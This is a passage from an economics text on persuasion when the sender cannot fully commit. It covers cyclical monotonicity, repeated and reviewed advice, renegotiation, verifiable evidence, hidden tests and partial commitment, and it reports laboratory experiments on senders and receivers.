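### Cyclical monotonicity

With more than two actions, a sender may gain by rearranging several messages at once even if no single swap helps him. Suppose a recruitment agency tells an employer which of three jobs suits each type of worker, and it earns these commissions:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
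| Worker type 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Worker type 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Worker type 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The agency has promised to recommend job 1 for type 1, job 2 for type 2 and job 3 for type 3. Swapping any two recommendations lowers its combined commission on those two workers from 4 to 3. But if it recommends job 2 for type 1, job 3 for type 2 and job 1 for type 3, its total commission rises from 6 to 9, and each job still gets one worker.

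Lin and Liu's general condition covers cycles of any length. Take any list of state-action pairs (ω₁, a₁), …, (ωₙ, aₙ) that occur with positive probability under the outcome x, and let aₙ₊₁ = a₁. The outcome is *cyclically monotone* for the sender if, for every such list,

Σ v(aᵢ, ωᵢ) ≥ Σ v(aᵢ₊₁, ωᵢ),

where both sums run over the list. They prove that an outcome can come from a credible policy with an obedient receiver if and only if it satisfies this condition and the obedience inequalities. They assume that the receiver doesn't randomize.

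The condition is necessary because moving a little probability around a cycle leaves the frequency of every recommendation unchanged, so the receiver can't detect it. To show that it is also sufficient, we can divide the population into cases of equal size, each with a state and a recommendation. Any deviation that preserves the frequencies rearranges the recommendations among the cases, and every rearrangement breaks up into separate cycles. If the whole rearrangement benefits the sender, at least one cycle must too. When the probabilities don't divide into equal cases, we can approximate them with ones that do.

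A cycle that passes through the same state or the same action twice splits into two shorter ones, so we only have to check a finite number of cycles. With two actions, checking swaps between two states is enough. The sender's gain from the first action over the second must then be at least as large in every state where he sometimes recommends the first as in any state where he sometimes recommends the second.

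The interim incentive constraint compares actions within each state, whereas cyclical monotonicity only compares totals around a cycle. Any outcome that satisfies the interim constraint is therefore cyclically monotone, but the reverse need not hold. In the earlier example, the investor loses 3 on a mediocre investment, and a committed adviser recommends investing in every good case and two thirds of the mediocre ones. The adviser gains 1 from either a good or a mediocre investment, so swapping one for the other gains him nothing, and swapping in a bad investment lowers his payoff by 2. His policy is therefore credible, and he gets 0.5 instead of 0.

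In the game with four bets, observing message frequencies is not enough to sustain the optimal policy without commitment. Under that policy, the sender recommends the wrong cautious bet a quarter of the time. If he swapped the mistaken recommendations in one state with those in the other, each recommendation would still occur half the time, but all of them would be right, and his payoff would double from 1 to 2.

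### Aligned and opposed gains

Suppose states and actions both have a natural order. If the sender's gain from a higher action rises strictly with the state, Lin and Liu show that an outcome is cyclically monotone exactly when a higher state never leads to a lower action. If, in addition, the receiver's gain from a higher action never rises with the state, the sender can't credibly convey any useful information. The used-car seller is an example with the directions reversed. When Lin and Liu let buyers compete and set the price, a committed seller would reveal the quality of every car, but a seller whose buyers see only message frequencies still can't credibly tell them anything useful.

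When both players' gains rise with the state and there are only two actions, some optimal policy is always credible. With more actions, it's possible that no optimal policy is credible. In one of Lin and Liu's examples, with two states and four actions, a committed sender gets 0.8375 by recommending two middle actions, each in both states. A credible policy can recommend at most one action in both states, because otherwise the sender could sometimes swap a higher action into the higher state. This limits him to at most 0.8, his payoff from saying nothing.

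In the uniform-quadratic model, observed frequencies remove the sender's incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the receiver believes the sender's reports as long as they are uniform between 0 and 1 overall. He then can't exaggerate in some states without understating others, and her average action is 1/2 however he assigns the reports. He therefore does best by telling the truth, for the same reason a committed sender does.

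### Why frequencies are enough for a state-independent sender

If the sender cares only about the receiver's action, rearranging his messages across states without changing their frequencies leaves his payoff unchanged. Both sides of the cyclical monotonicity condition are then equal, so every obedient policy is credible. The prosecutor gets his 60% of convictions if the judge can check that he says "guilty" in exactly 60% of cases, because he can no longer say it every time. Every obedient policy is also credible whenever the sender's payoff is the sum of one term that depends only on the state and another that depends only on the action.

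However, he is only indifferent to swaps. If he got slightly more from convicting an innocent defendant than a guilty one, he would swap like the car seller, and his policy would fail. If he got slightly more from convicting the guilty, he would strictly prefer to keep to the policy.

In 2002 the National Association of Securities Dealers imposed a rule of this kind on US stockbrokers, who tend to be too optimistic about the shares they recommend. It required brokerages to publish the distribution of their recommendations. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, cite studies finding that "buy" recommendations fell from 60% to 42% of the total when the rule came in, and that share prices responded more strongly to them. We would expect this if the published frequencies made the advice more credible, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that the rule alone was responsible.

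### A receiver who keeps count

A receiver who hears advice repeatedly can enforce the message frequencies herself. In *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback*, the sender advises the same receiver in every period and never observes her actions, like a doctor who can't see whether a patient takes the prescribed medicine. The receiver divides time into long blocks and sets a quota for each message. If the sender repeats a message after its quota is used up, she treats it as a different message whose quota isn't.

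Suppose the judge sets quotas of 600 "guilty" and 400 "innocent" messages for each block of 1,000 cases. If the prosecutor says "guilty" every time, the judge convicts the first 600 defendants and acquits the rest. He would also get 600 convictions by following his optimal policy, so he is willing to follow it. By chance, an honest prosecutor will sometimes say "guilty" slightly more or less often than 600 times. On average, the judge overrides about 12 messages in 1,000, and this proportion shrinks as the blocks get longer.

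More generally, the players can sustain any payoffs they could get when the receiver sees the message frequencies, as well as any average of such payoffs. If the state in each period is independent of earlier ones, they can't sustain any others. If states persist, the receiver can also look for patterns, such as whether every second message repeats the one before. In one example, this gives her a payoff of 7/3, while checking frequencies alone never gives her more than 2.

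These results use *uniform equilibrium*, which requires only that no sufficiently patient player can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating. The judge's quotas depend on this tolerance. When the prosecutor has said "innocent" more than 400 times, she has to convict people she knows to be innocent, in about 6 of every 1,000 cases on average. He never sees her verdicts, so acquitting these people wouldn't affect his later advice. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium she would acquit them, and the quotas would no longer constrain him. Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos showed in 2022 that under this stricter concept, with independent states, repetition doesn't raise the payoff of a sender whose preferences don't depend on the state. The prosecutor therefore gets 60% if the equilibrium concept allows the judge's rare wrongful convictions, and nothing if it doesn't.

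### A public record of past advice

Many senders, such as online sellers, advise a new receiver each time. A customer who buys only once has no reason to keep to a quota, but she can read reviews and ignore a seller who has lied. In an example from Best and Quigley, a third of the products are worth 3 and the rest 1. The price is 2, and the seller earns 1 per sale. With commitment, he would recommend all the good products and half of the bad ones, and sell 2/3 of all products.

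Suppose that reviews always reveal the true quality, and that customers ignore the seller for a while after a bad review. This punishment deters him from recommending a bad product only if it costs him at least the 1 he earns from the sale. If he always tells the truth, he is never punished and earns 1/3. If he recommends half of the bad products, as a committed seller would, each of those sales earns him 1 and the punishment then costs him 1, so he again earns 1/3, half of his persuasion payoff.

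If reviews are sometimes wrong, even an honest seller gets punished. When a review is correct with probability p, the punishment has to be 1/p to deter lying, and his payoff falls to (2p − 1)/(3p):

| Accuracy of reviews | Seller's average payoff |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.22 |
| 60% | 0.11 |

Best and Quigley prove that a patient sender with a full public record gets his persuasion payoff if and only if reviews are perfectly accurate and his optimal policy is deterministic. For generic payoffs in finite games, Kamenica and Lin's theorem implies that a sender whose optimal policy is deterministic gets his persuasion payoff from a single round of cheap talk. In those games, a full public record can raise the sender's payoff above what cheap talk gives him, as it does for the online seller, but it gives him his full persuasion payoff only when a single round of cheap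 talk would too.

Repeated advice is more useful when actions are continuous. In the uniform-quadratic model with b = 0.1, the sender gains at most 0.01 by exaggerating once. If all later receivers ignored him as a result, he would lose about 0.083 in every future period. He will therefore tell the truth as long as he values the next period at least 11% as much as the present one. Full disclosure is deterministic, so receivers never have to carry out this punishment.

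A less detailed record can work better. Best and Quigley describe a *review aggregator* that shows customers only whether a seller's rating is good or bad. A good rating lasts for many periods, after which the aggregator tests whether the seller's recommendations over that time match his policy. If he fails, he gets a bad rating for a fixed time, during which customers ignore him. Customers don't know when the next test is due, so they can respond only to his average behaviour. He can recommend some bad products without being punished for each one, and he almost always passes if he keeps to his policy. His payoff comes arbitrarily close to the persuasion payoff. According to *Persuasion for the long run*, the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, coarse statistics can support any communication that the sender prefers to one-shot cheap talk, without loss.

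A seller may also benefit if customers suspect that he always follows a fixed policy. Luo and Wolitzky explain in *Marginal Reputation* (2024) that a patient seller gets at least his persuasion payoff in every Nash equilibrium if customers see past messages and states and think there is some chance that he is committed to the optimal policy. He can build a reputation by imitating a committed seller.

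### Punishments the players would rather forget

If the sender and receiver both stay in the relationship, they may agree to cancel a punishment that hurts them both. Suppose the same judge and prosecutor meet repeatedly, and the truth comes out after every case. The prosecutor could tell the truth and the judge could convict exactly the guilty, with the judge threatening to ignore him forever after one lie. But if she ignored him, she would decide correctly only 70% of the time instead of 100%. After a lie, both would rather start afresh, and a prosecutor who expects this has little to fear from lying.

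Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, therefore rule out any equilibrium in which the players could reach a point where both would gain by switching to another part of the same equilibrium. The receiver must then do at least as well as usual while she is punishing the sender. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that this requirement keeps her payoff a fixed distance below what she would get if she knew the state and acted on it, however patient the players are. The theorem requires that she has a different best action in each state and that the players disagree at least a little.

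We can apply their conditions to the courtroom with a prior of 0.3. Suppose the prosecutor normally tells the truth, and the judge convicts all the guilty and a fraction x of the innocent as a concession to him. He gets 0.3 + 0.7x and she gets 1 − 0.7x. To punish him for a lie without hurting herself, she acquits all the innocent and convicts the guilty with probability c. During the punishment he could get c by always saying "guilty", so c can't exceed his normal payoff. Her payoff from the punishment is 0.7 + 0.3c, so she is willing to carry it out only if

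0.7 + 0.3(0.3 + 0.7x) ≥ 1 − 0.7x.

This gives x ≥ 3/13, so the judge has to convict at least 23% of innocent defendants and decides justly at most 84% of the time. The prosecutor wins convictions in at least 46% of cases, even on the terms most favourable to the judge. He can get arbitrarily close to his persuasion payoff of 60% in other renegotiation-proof equilibria, so renegotiation limits only the judge in this game.

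In the uniform-quadratic model, the receiver's best renegotiation-proof payoff falls as the sender's bias grows, whereas without renegotiation a patient receiver can get the same payoff whatever the bias. Kivinen and Kuzmics assume for simplicity that the players see each other's full strategies after each round, but their main theorem still holds if the players see only the state, the message and the action.

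### Messages that can be vague but not false

Evidence can restrict a sender even if he speaks only once. Titova and Zhang study a game in which the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, and he can be vague but can't lie. They show that he gets his persuasion payoff in equilibrium if and only if some optimal outcome is deterministic and *incentive compatible*, which they use to mean that he never gains by proving the state.

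The prosecutor's optimal outcome is incentive compatible, because the judge convicts all the guilty and the prosecutor doesn't want to prove anyone's innocence. But it isn't deterministic, so to carry it out he would have to make one true statement about 3/7 of innocent defendants and a different one about the rest. The statement that leads to a conviction is true of every innocent defendant, so he would always make it. The result is the equilibrium mentioned earlier, in which the judge convicts only the guilty 30%.

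The prosecutor can do better if there are more details to be truthful about. Suppose innocent defendants come in seven types, each making up 10% of all defendants, that differ in something unrelated to the crime, such as the day of the week they were born. The prosecutor can then say, "The defendant is guilty or was born on a Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday." This is true of the 30% who are guilty and another 30% who are innocent, so the judge is willing to convict. He can't say it of an innocent defendant born on a Thursday, and if he says something else, she can assume the defendant is innocent and acquit. He therefore gets the full 60% of defendants convicted. With cheap talk these details wouldn't help, because he could lie about the birthday too.

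Titova and Zhang prove that a deterministic optimal outcome exists when the state varies continuously. If the receiver also has only two actions, the sender always gets his persuasion payoff. With a finite number of states and two actions, he gets close to it if no single state is very likely.

### Hiding the number of tests

A sender often has to produce his evidence, and the receiver doesn't know how much of it the sender has seen. Drug companies, for example, can run trials and report only the favourable ones. Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, study a sender who doesn't initially know the state. He privately designs and runs a random number of tests, then chooses which results to show. He can't fake a result, but the receiver doesn't know how many tests he was able to run.

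Suppose a prosecutor can order either one or two forensic tests, with equal probability. A committed prosecutor would use a single test that always implicates the guilty and also implicates 3/7 of the innocent. If he used this test without commitment, then half the time he would get two chances to implicate an innocent defendant. He would implicate 55% of innocent defendants on average, and the judge's posterior probability of guilt after a positive result would be only 0.44, so she would acquit.

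The prosecutor can correct for this by choosing a more accurate test, so that he implicates 32% of innocent defendants with one test and 54% with two. The average is 43%, or 3/7, the same as under the optimal policy. The judge's posterior after a positive result is 0.5, so she convicts, and the prosecutor gets his persuasion payoff of 60%.

Arieli and Stewart show that such a test exists in general if the sender can always run at least one test and the receiver has a *punishing action*, which is an action, possibly random, that is optimal for her at some belief and that the sender never prefers, in any state, to any action the optimal policy uses. She takes this action if he shows her an unexpected test. If the sender's preferences don't depend on the state, the receiver always has a punishing action, namely the one he likes least among those the policy uses.

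For other senders, finding the right test can be complicated, and Arieli and Stewart use a fixed-point theorem to prove that it exists. In one example, the sender runs three tests, uses one to learn the state, and shows whichever result of the other two leads to the action he wants. A result that is more common in state 0 than in state 1 persuades the receiver that the state is probably 1, because she knows how he chooses which result to show.

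The result can fail without a punishing action. If the sender prefers what the receiver does after silence in some states, he can use a spare test to learn when to stay silent.

The prosecutor must also always be able to run at least one test. Suppose he occasionally has none. If the judge convicted when he showed her nothing, he would hide every negative result, so she has to acquit. Some guilty defendants then go free, although the optimal policy convicts them all. Arieli and Stewart show that, for a sender whose preferences don't depend on the state, the probability of having no test can't exceed a limit if the policy is to be replicated. The limit is the lowest probability, across states, of the action he likes least among those the policy uses. For the prosecutor it is zero.

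### Proof that the receiver can't dismiss

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion in a similar model. Their sender, whose preferences do not depend on the state, first runs a public test, then may run more tests in private and show only some of the results. They have drug companies in mind, which must register some trials in advance but can run others after approval. Even when reporting is compulsory, many companies are late. Of 4,209 trials due to report results in 2018 and 2019, only about 41% did so within the required year.

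If the receiver knows that the sender can run, say, five extra tests, the sender can run five that reveal nothing and show her all of them. She then knows that he isn't hiding anything, and he gets his persuasion payoff in every equilibrium. The difficulty arises when she doesn't know how many tests he can run.

A seller's product is good with probability 0.2. The buyer buys nothing if she thinks this probability is below 1/3, the basic version if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and the premium version if it is higher. The seller earns 0, 2 and 3 respectively. If he could commit to a test, he would choose one that leaves her belief at either 0 or 1/3, and earn 1.2 on average.

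Suppose the public test puts her belief at 1/3, and there is a 50% chance that the seller can run one more test. If he can, he will find out whether the product is good. If it is, he proves it and sells the premium version, and if it isn't, he says nothing and hopes to sell the basic one. But when he says nothing, the buyer now thinks that the product is good with probability

(1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3) = 0.2,

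so she buys nothing. By a formula that Dai and colleagues derive for games of this kind, the seller's best equilibrium gives him 1.05. This is less than his persuasion payoff but more than the 0.6 he would get by revealing everything.

Dai and colleagues call a belief *credible* if the sender couldn't gain by proving any of the states the belief allows. Titova and Zhang make the same comparison. The belief of 1/3 isn't credible, because proof that the product is good would raise the seller's earnings from 2 to 3. Dai and colleagues show that, when states and actions have a natural order, the sender can get his persuasion payoff for every distribution of the number of tests if and only if his optimal policy leads only to credible beliefs. Otherwise, he gets less for some distributions in which many different numbers are reasonably likely, though he can still get close to that payoff if the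 receiver is almost sure of the number.

The prosecutor's beliefs are credible because he already gets a conviction whenever he could prove guilt, so he gets his 60% in both models. The two papers disagree about the seller. Arieli and Stewart's theorem gives him 1.2 whatever the distribution, as long as he can always run at least one test.

The results differ because they make different assumptions about what the receiver may believe after unexpected evidence. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem uses weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which puts no limits on such beliefs. If the seller unexpectedly proves that his product is good, the buyer may still conclude that it is bad and buy nothing, so the seller gains nothing from the proof. Dai and colleagues require the buyer to believe the proof, which seems more reasonable when the evidence is conclusive.

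Arieli and Stewart also consider a version of their model in which the receiver must respect the evidence. The sender still gets his persuasion payoff if, for every set of states the evidence might leave open, the receiver has a punishing response that is optimal for some belief about those states. With state-independent preferences, this condition is equivalent to requiring that all the policy's beliefs be credible, so the two papers agree once they treat proof the same way.

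The condition also holds in some games where the sender's payoff depends on the state. One is a model of price discrimination in which a consumer privately learns about how much he values a product and chooses what to show a monopolist. He can get the best outcome that any information policy could give him. In that outcome, he always buys when the product is worth more to him than it costs to make, and the monopolist earns no more than she would by charging everyone the same price.

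All these results concern the sender's best equilibrium. Dai and colleagues show that if there is no upper limit on how many tests he might be able to run, there is also an equilibrium in which he reveals the state in the public test. He does so because the receiver would otherwise assume that he was hiding the worst result consistent with what he had shown her. In that equilibrium the seller earns only 0.6, even if the buyer is almost certain how many tests he can run.

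## Policies that bind only some of the time, in theory and in the laboratory

A sender may be able to commit without being sure of keeping his word. A government can announce how its central bank will report on the economy, then lean on the bank to publish something more cheerful. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, model this with a single number χ, the probability that the announced policy binds:

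- The sender publicly announces a signal policy π.
- Chance draws the state. With probability χ, π generates the message. Otherwise the sender sees the state and sends whatever he likes.
- The receiver sees the policy and the message, but not whether the policy was binding. She then acts.

If χ = 1, this is persuasion with commitment, and if χ = 0, it is cheap talk.

Let σ(m | ω) be the probability that an unbound sender sends message m in state ω. The receiver updates as if all messages came from the mixture χπ + (1 − χ)σ, so the obedience inequalities apply to the mixture. The interim incentive constraint applies only to σ, so the announced policy π can require messages that the sender would rather not send. The sender can therefore choose π to offset what he will do when it doesn't bind.

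### The prosecutor's stricter policy

With a prior of 0.3, a fully committed prosecutor says "guilty" about all guilty defendants and 3/7 of innocent ones. Suppose he announces this policy when it binds with probability χ = 0.8. If it doesn't bind, he says "guilty" about everyone, so he says it about an innocent defendant with probability 0.8 × 3/7 + 0.2 = 0.54. The judge's posterior after "guilty" is then 0.44, and she acquits.

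He can win her back by announcing a stricter policy. If the policy says "guilty" about a fraction y of the innocent, the overall fraction is χy + (1 − χ). Setting this equal to 3/7 gives

y = 1 − 4/(7χ).

With χ = 0.8, y is 2/7. He wins 50% of cases when the policy binds and all of them when it doesn't, which averages to 60%.

| Probability that the policy binds | Innocent called "guilty" under the policy | Innocent called "guilty" overall | Convictions |
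|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 43% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 43% | 60% |
| 4/7 | 0% | 43% | 60% |
| Below 4/7 | any | more than 43% if unbound senders say "guilty" | 0% |

At χ = 4/7 the policy is completely honest, so the prosecutor can't make it stricter. Below 4/7, no policy can win a conviction. When the policy doesn't bind him, the prosecutor sends only the messages most likely to lead to a conviction. Innocent defendants who get these messages make up at least 0.7(1 − χ) of all defendants, which is more than 0.3, while guilty ones make up at most 0.3. The judge must therefore acquit after at least one of these messages. Since no other message is more likely to lead to a conviction, she never convicts, as in cheap talk.

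The judge decides correctly 70% of the time whatever χ is. The prosecutor's payoff stays the same as χ falls from 1 to 4/7, and is zero below that.

These figures assume that the players reach the prosecutor's favourite equilibrium. With χ = 0.8 and the policy above, there is another equilibrium in which the judge always acquits. An unbound prosecutor then has no reason to prefer one message to another, so he might call the innocent "guilty" and the guilty "innocent". This lowers the judge's posterior after "guilty" to 0.44, so she is right to acquit. In *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, Lipnowski and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to justify choosing the sender's favourite equilibrium when his power to commit is weak.

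### How much commitment other senders need

The prosecutor's threshold of 4/7 is the share of innocent defendants he reports honestly under his optimal policy. The adviser whose investor loses 3 on a mediocre investment has to say "wait" in only a third of mediocre cases, so he gets his full persuasion payoff of 0.5 if χ is at least 1/3. When the investment is bad, he says "wait" whether or not the policy binds.

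In the game with four bets on two states, the optimal policy recommends the wrong cautious bet a quarter of the time, but an unbound sender always recommends the right one. If the announced policy binds with probability χ, it must therefore be wrong with probability 1/(4χ) to keep the overall error rate at a quarter. Its recommendations carry no information when χ is 1/2 and are always wrong when χ is 1/4. The receiver still learns enough from the unbound sender's honest messages to bet cautiously, and the sender gets his persuasion payoff of 1.

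### A central bank under pressure

With more than two actions, the receiver can benefit when the sender's policy is less likely to bind. In the main example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The firm can invest nothing, a small amount (1) or a large amount (2). In a good economy, a small investment earns the firm 3/4 and a large one earns 1. In a bad economy, a small investment loses 1/4 and a large one loses 1. The firm therefore makes a large investment if it believes the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, and none if it believes the probability is below 1/4. The prior probability of a good economy is 1/2.

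The leader announces how the central bank will report. With full commitment, the bank sends "high" and "medium" equally often, and the firm's posterior is 3/4 after "high" and 1/4 after "medium". As usual, the firm breaks ties in the leader's favour, so it invests 2 after "high" and 1 after "medium".

| Probability that the policy binds | "High" | "Medium" | "Low" | Average investment | Firm's expected profit |
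|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| 2/3 | 67% | 0% | 33% | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Below 2/3 | no information | | | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The firm learns more when χ is 0.7 because the leader's reports limit how many bad economies the bank can disguise. The leader always sends "high", so the economy is bad and the report is "high" in at least 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of all cases. The firm makes a large investment only if the economy is good and the report is "high" in three times as many cases, or 45%. That leaves only 5% of cases in which the economy is good and the report is "medium". These can disguise another 15% in which it is bad, so the bank has to reveal the remaining 20% as bad. The firm avoids investing in those cases and earns more.

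Lipnowski and colleagues call this *productive mistrust*. The receiver can gain if a committed sender's bad news hides something useful, as "medium" does here. For generic receiver payoffs, they prove that at some prior, some fall in χ makes her strictly better off. This holds except when, for every prior over two states, some optimal policy under commitment uses only messages that reveal the state or give the sender the best payoff he could get at any belief about those states. The prosecutor's policy has this form, since "innocent" reveals the state and "guilty" gets him a conviction, so the judge doesn't gain when the prosecutor becomes less able to commit.

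### The general solution and sudden losses

Lipnowski and colleagues solve the problem for any sender with state-independent preferences by combining the two envelopes used earlier for cheap talk and persuasion. Let s be the sender's payoff from each of the messages he likes best in an equilibrium. An unbound sender uses only these messages, so they must occur with probability at least 1 − χ in every state. The quasiconcave envelope gives the best payoff from such messages, as in cheap talk.

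The other messages come only from the announced policy. These messages can mix good and bad news as a committed sender's would, except that none can be worth more than s to the sender, because an unbound sender would then switch to it. We therefore cap the sender's payoff function at s before taking its concave envelope. The solution is the best way to divide the prior between the two groups of messages.

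Raising χ never lowers the sender's best payoff, but a slight fall in χ can reduce that payoff sharply. For example, the leader's payoff drops from 1.33 to 1 when χ falls below 2/3. Lipnowski and colleagues show that such a drop occurs for some prior and some χ unless a receiver who knew the state would give the sender his best possible payoff in every state. In that case, the sender doesn't need commitment at any prior.

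For almost all receiver payoffs, however, the sender's payoff approaches his persuasion payoff as χ approaches 1. An exception is the seller whose customer buys only if she is certain that the product works. If there is any chance that he is unbound, she can't be certain, so his payoff falls from 1/2 to 0.

The theorem guarantees that the seller can tolerate some lapses in commitment, but the number he can tolerate may be very small. If he cuts his price slightly, as in the earlier example, his optimal policy under commitment recommends only 1% of the broken products. He keeps his full persuasion payoff if χ is at least 0.99, but gets nothing if χ is lower.

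The chance that a policy binds may also depend on the state. For example, an autocrat may find it easier to influence the media in good times. Lipnowski and colleagues' method extends to this case. The prosecutor's policy must bind at least 4/7 of the time when the defendant is innocent, but it need never bind when the defendant is guilty, because the prosecutor would say "guilty" anyway. Lipnowski and colleagues also find that the sender's best payoff is the same if he learns whether the policy will bind before he announces it.

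Daehong Min studied a version in which the sender's payoff can depend on the state. According to Lipnowski and colleagues, he found that a higher χ, the probability of commitment, still never hurts the sender, and that in the uniform-quadratic model both players do strictly better with some chance of commitment than with none.

### Testing partial commitment in the laboratory

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested how people use partial commitment and whether it matters that they can lie. In their version of the courtroom game, a computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones, so the prior on red was 1/3. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the ball's colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red.

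The sender first chose a policy, which the receiver could see. He then learned the colour and could secretly revise what he would say. The message came from the original policy with probability 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the treatment, and at 100% there was no revision stage. The message could be "red", "blue" or blank. In half the treatments the sender could send any of these, while in the other half he could only name the true colour or leave the message blank.

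Fréchette and colleagues recruited 384 New York University undergraduates for 24 sessions, four in each of six treatments. Each participant took part in one treatment and kept the same role for 25 paid rounds, with a new random partner each round. The main analysis uses the last ten rounds, when participants had more experience.

The theory predicts that commitment makes messages more informative when senders can lie and less informative when they can't. When senders can lie, the threshold is 1/2, so messages should be useless at 20% commitment, and 80% and 100% should produce the same outcome. When senders can't lie, a sender without commitment proves that the ball is red whenever it is, so the receiver infers from a blank message that it is blue. Commitment lets the sender hide information by also leaving the message blank when the ball is red.

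To measure how much information senders provided, the experimenters calculated the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfectly Bayesian receiver would make:

| Probability that the policy binds | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders can lie: predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Senders can lie: observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Senders can't lie: predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
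| Senders can't lie: observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

As predicted, commitment made senders more informative when they could lie and less informative when they couldn't. When they could lie, senders were almost equally informative at 80% and 100% commitment. But the experiment can't show whether information collapses near the threshold of 1/2, because no treatment was close to it.

### What senders did when they could revise

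The revisions test the interim constraint directly, because the same person chooses a message before and after learning the state. In the 80% treatment with lying, the senders' original policies had an average correlation of 0.43, but their revised messages had a correlation of only 0.02. Senders who had promised to say "blue" about a blue ball often switched to "red" when they saw one. When senders couldn't lie, the correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.99, because they revealed red balls they had promised to conceal.

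Behaviour was therefore close to the theory once senders knew the colour. Most of the departures came from the policies they announced beforehand. When senders could lie and their policy bound 80% of the time, the experimenters sorted the strategies into four clusters:

| Typical strategy | Share of strategies | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equilibrium | 46% | 0.51 |
| "Red" whatever the colour, in both stages | 30% | 0.01 |
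| Reluctant to lie | 9% | 0.64 |
| Other | 15% | 0.20 |

Fréchette and colleagues call the 30% *commitment blind*, because these senders announced the policy they would have followed without commitment. When lying was impossible, 33% of strategies fitted the same description. In both stages, those senders revealed red balls and left the message blank for blue ones, so the receiver learned almost everything.

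Commitment blindness therefore makes senders less informative when they can lie and more informative when they can't. This could explain why the correlation at full commitment was 0.34 with lying possible and 0.77 without it, although the theory predicts 0.50 for both. A general dislike of lying can't explain the gap, because it would make senders more informative when lying was possible. A statistical model with these types of sender and random mistakes reproduces 70% to 80% of the gap, but this support is limited because the model takes its typical strategies from the data for each treatment. The experiment also doesn't show whether commitment-blind senders misunderstood commitment, misjudged the receivers or found the first stage too complicated.

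The shortfall when senders could lie also depends on the measure. The correlation does not count evidence too weak to change a Bayesian receiver's guess. Fréchette and colleagues also compare the average posterior probability of red when the ball is red with the average when it is blue. At full commitment the difference was 0.30, slightly above the predicted 0.25. At 20% commitment it was 0.11 instead of zero, which fits earlier cheap-talk experiments in which senders revealed more than equilibrium predicts.

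### Receivers who obey only sometimes

Receivers considered how likely the policy was to bind. When senders could lie and commitment was complete, receivers guessed red more often after the message "red" if the announced policy made that message more informative. When the policy bound only 20% of the time, they largely ignored it, as they should have.

Receivers did not follow Bayes' rule closely. *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"* (2022) describes a simpler treatment with full commitment and no blank message. Receivers guessed red only 57% of the time when their posterior should have been above 1/2, and 11% of the time when it should have been below. The message's wording also influenced them, although only the posterior should have mattered. When the posterior was at least 1/2, they guessed red 62% of the time if the message was "red" but 38% if it was "blue".

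Most receivers still behaved consistently. For 89% of receivers, a personal cutoff explained more than 80% of their guesses. Some needed much stronger evidence than a Bayesian would, and others needed less.

The optimal policy relies on receivers obeying when they are indifferent, and many real receivers wouldn't. Fréchette and colleagues therefore estimate that a fully committed sender who could lie should have aimed for a correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.50. He would still have done better with a partly random policy than with full disclosure, and better with full disclosure than by saying nothing. The main lesson of the persuasion model holds for these receivers, but the sender should give them more than the minimum reason to obey.

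Senders also responded when receivers became harder to persuade. In another treatment in the supplement, receivers earned only 67 cents for correctly guessing red, which raised the posterior they needed to guess red from 1/2 to 3/4. The difference in average posteriors rose from 0.30 to 0.42, a smaller increase than the theory's prediction of 0.25 to 0.63. Some senders kept using policies that would no longer persuade a Bayesian receiver.

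### Experiments with recommendations

A salesperson who profits from either of two products can credibly recommend the better one. Chung and Harbaugh (2019), in *Biased recommendations from biased and unbiased experts*, tested a similar game, where the expert gained from two of the decision maker's actions but not from her outside option. Behaviour largely matched the theory. When the expert's payoffs from the two actions were similar enough, recommendations made the decision maker less likely to take the outside option.

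However, experts didn't always give honest advice, even when the decision maker knew they were unbiased. They tended to recommend the action she already favoured, and she discounted such recommendations. Chung and Harbaugh conclude that revealing an expert's incentives can improve communication but doesn't guarantee unbiased advice.

Obedience is more complicated when several receivers' choices affect one another. In an experiment by Ziegler, when each receiver had more reason to act if the others did, public messages worked best, as the theory predicts. When each had less reason to act if the others did, the theory predicts that private messages will be more persuasive, but public ones worked just as well. Senders noticed this and used public messages more often.
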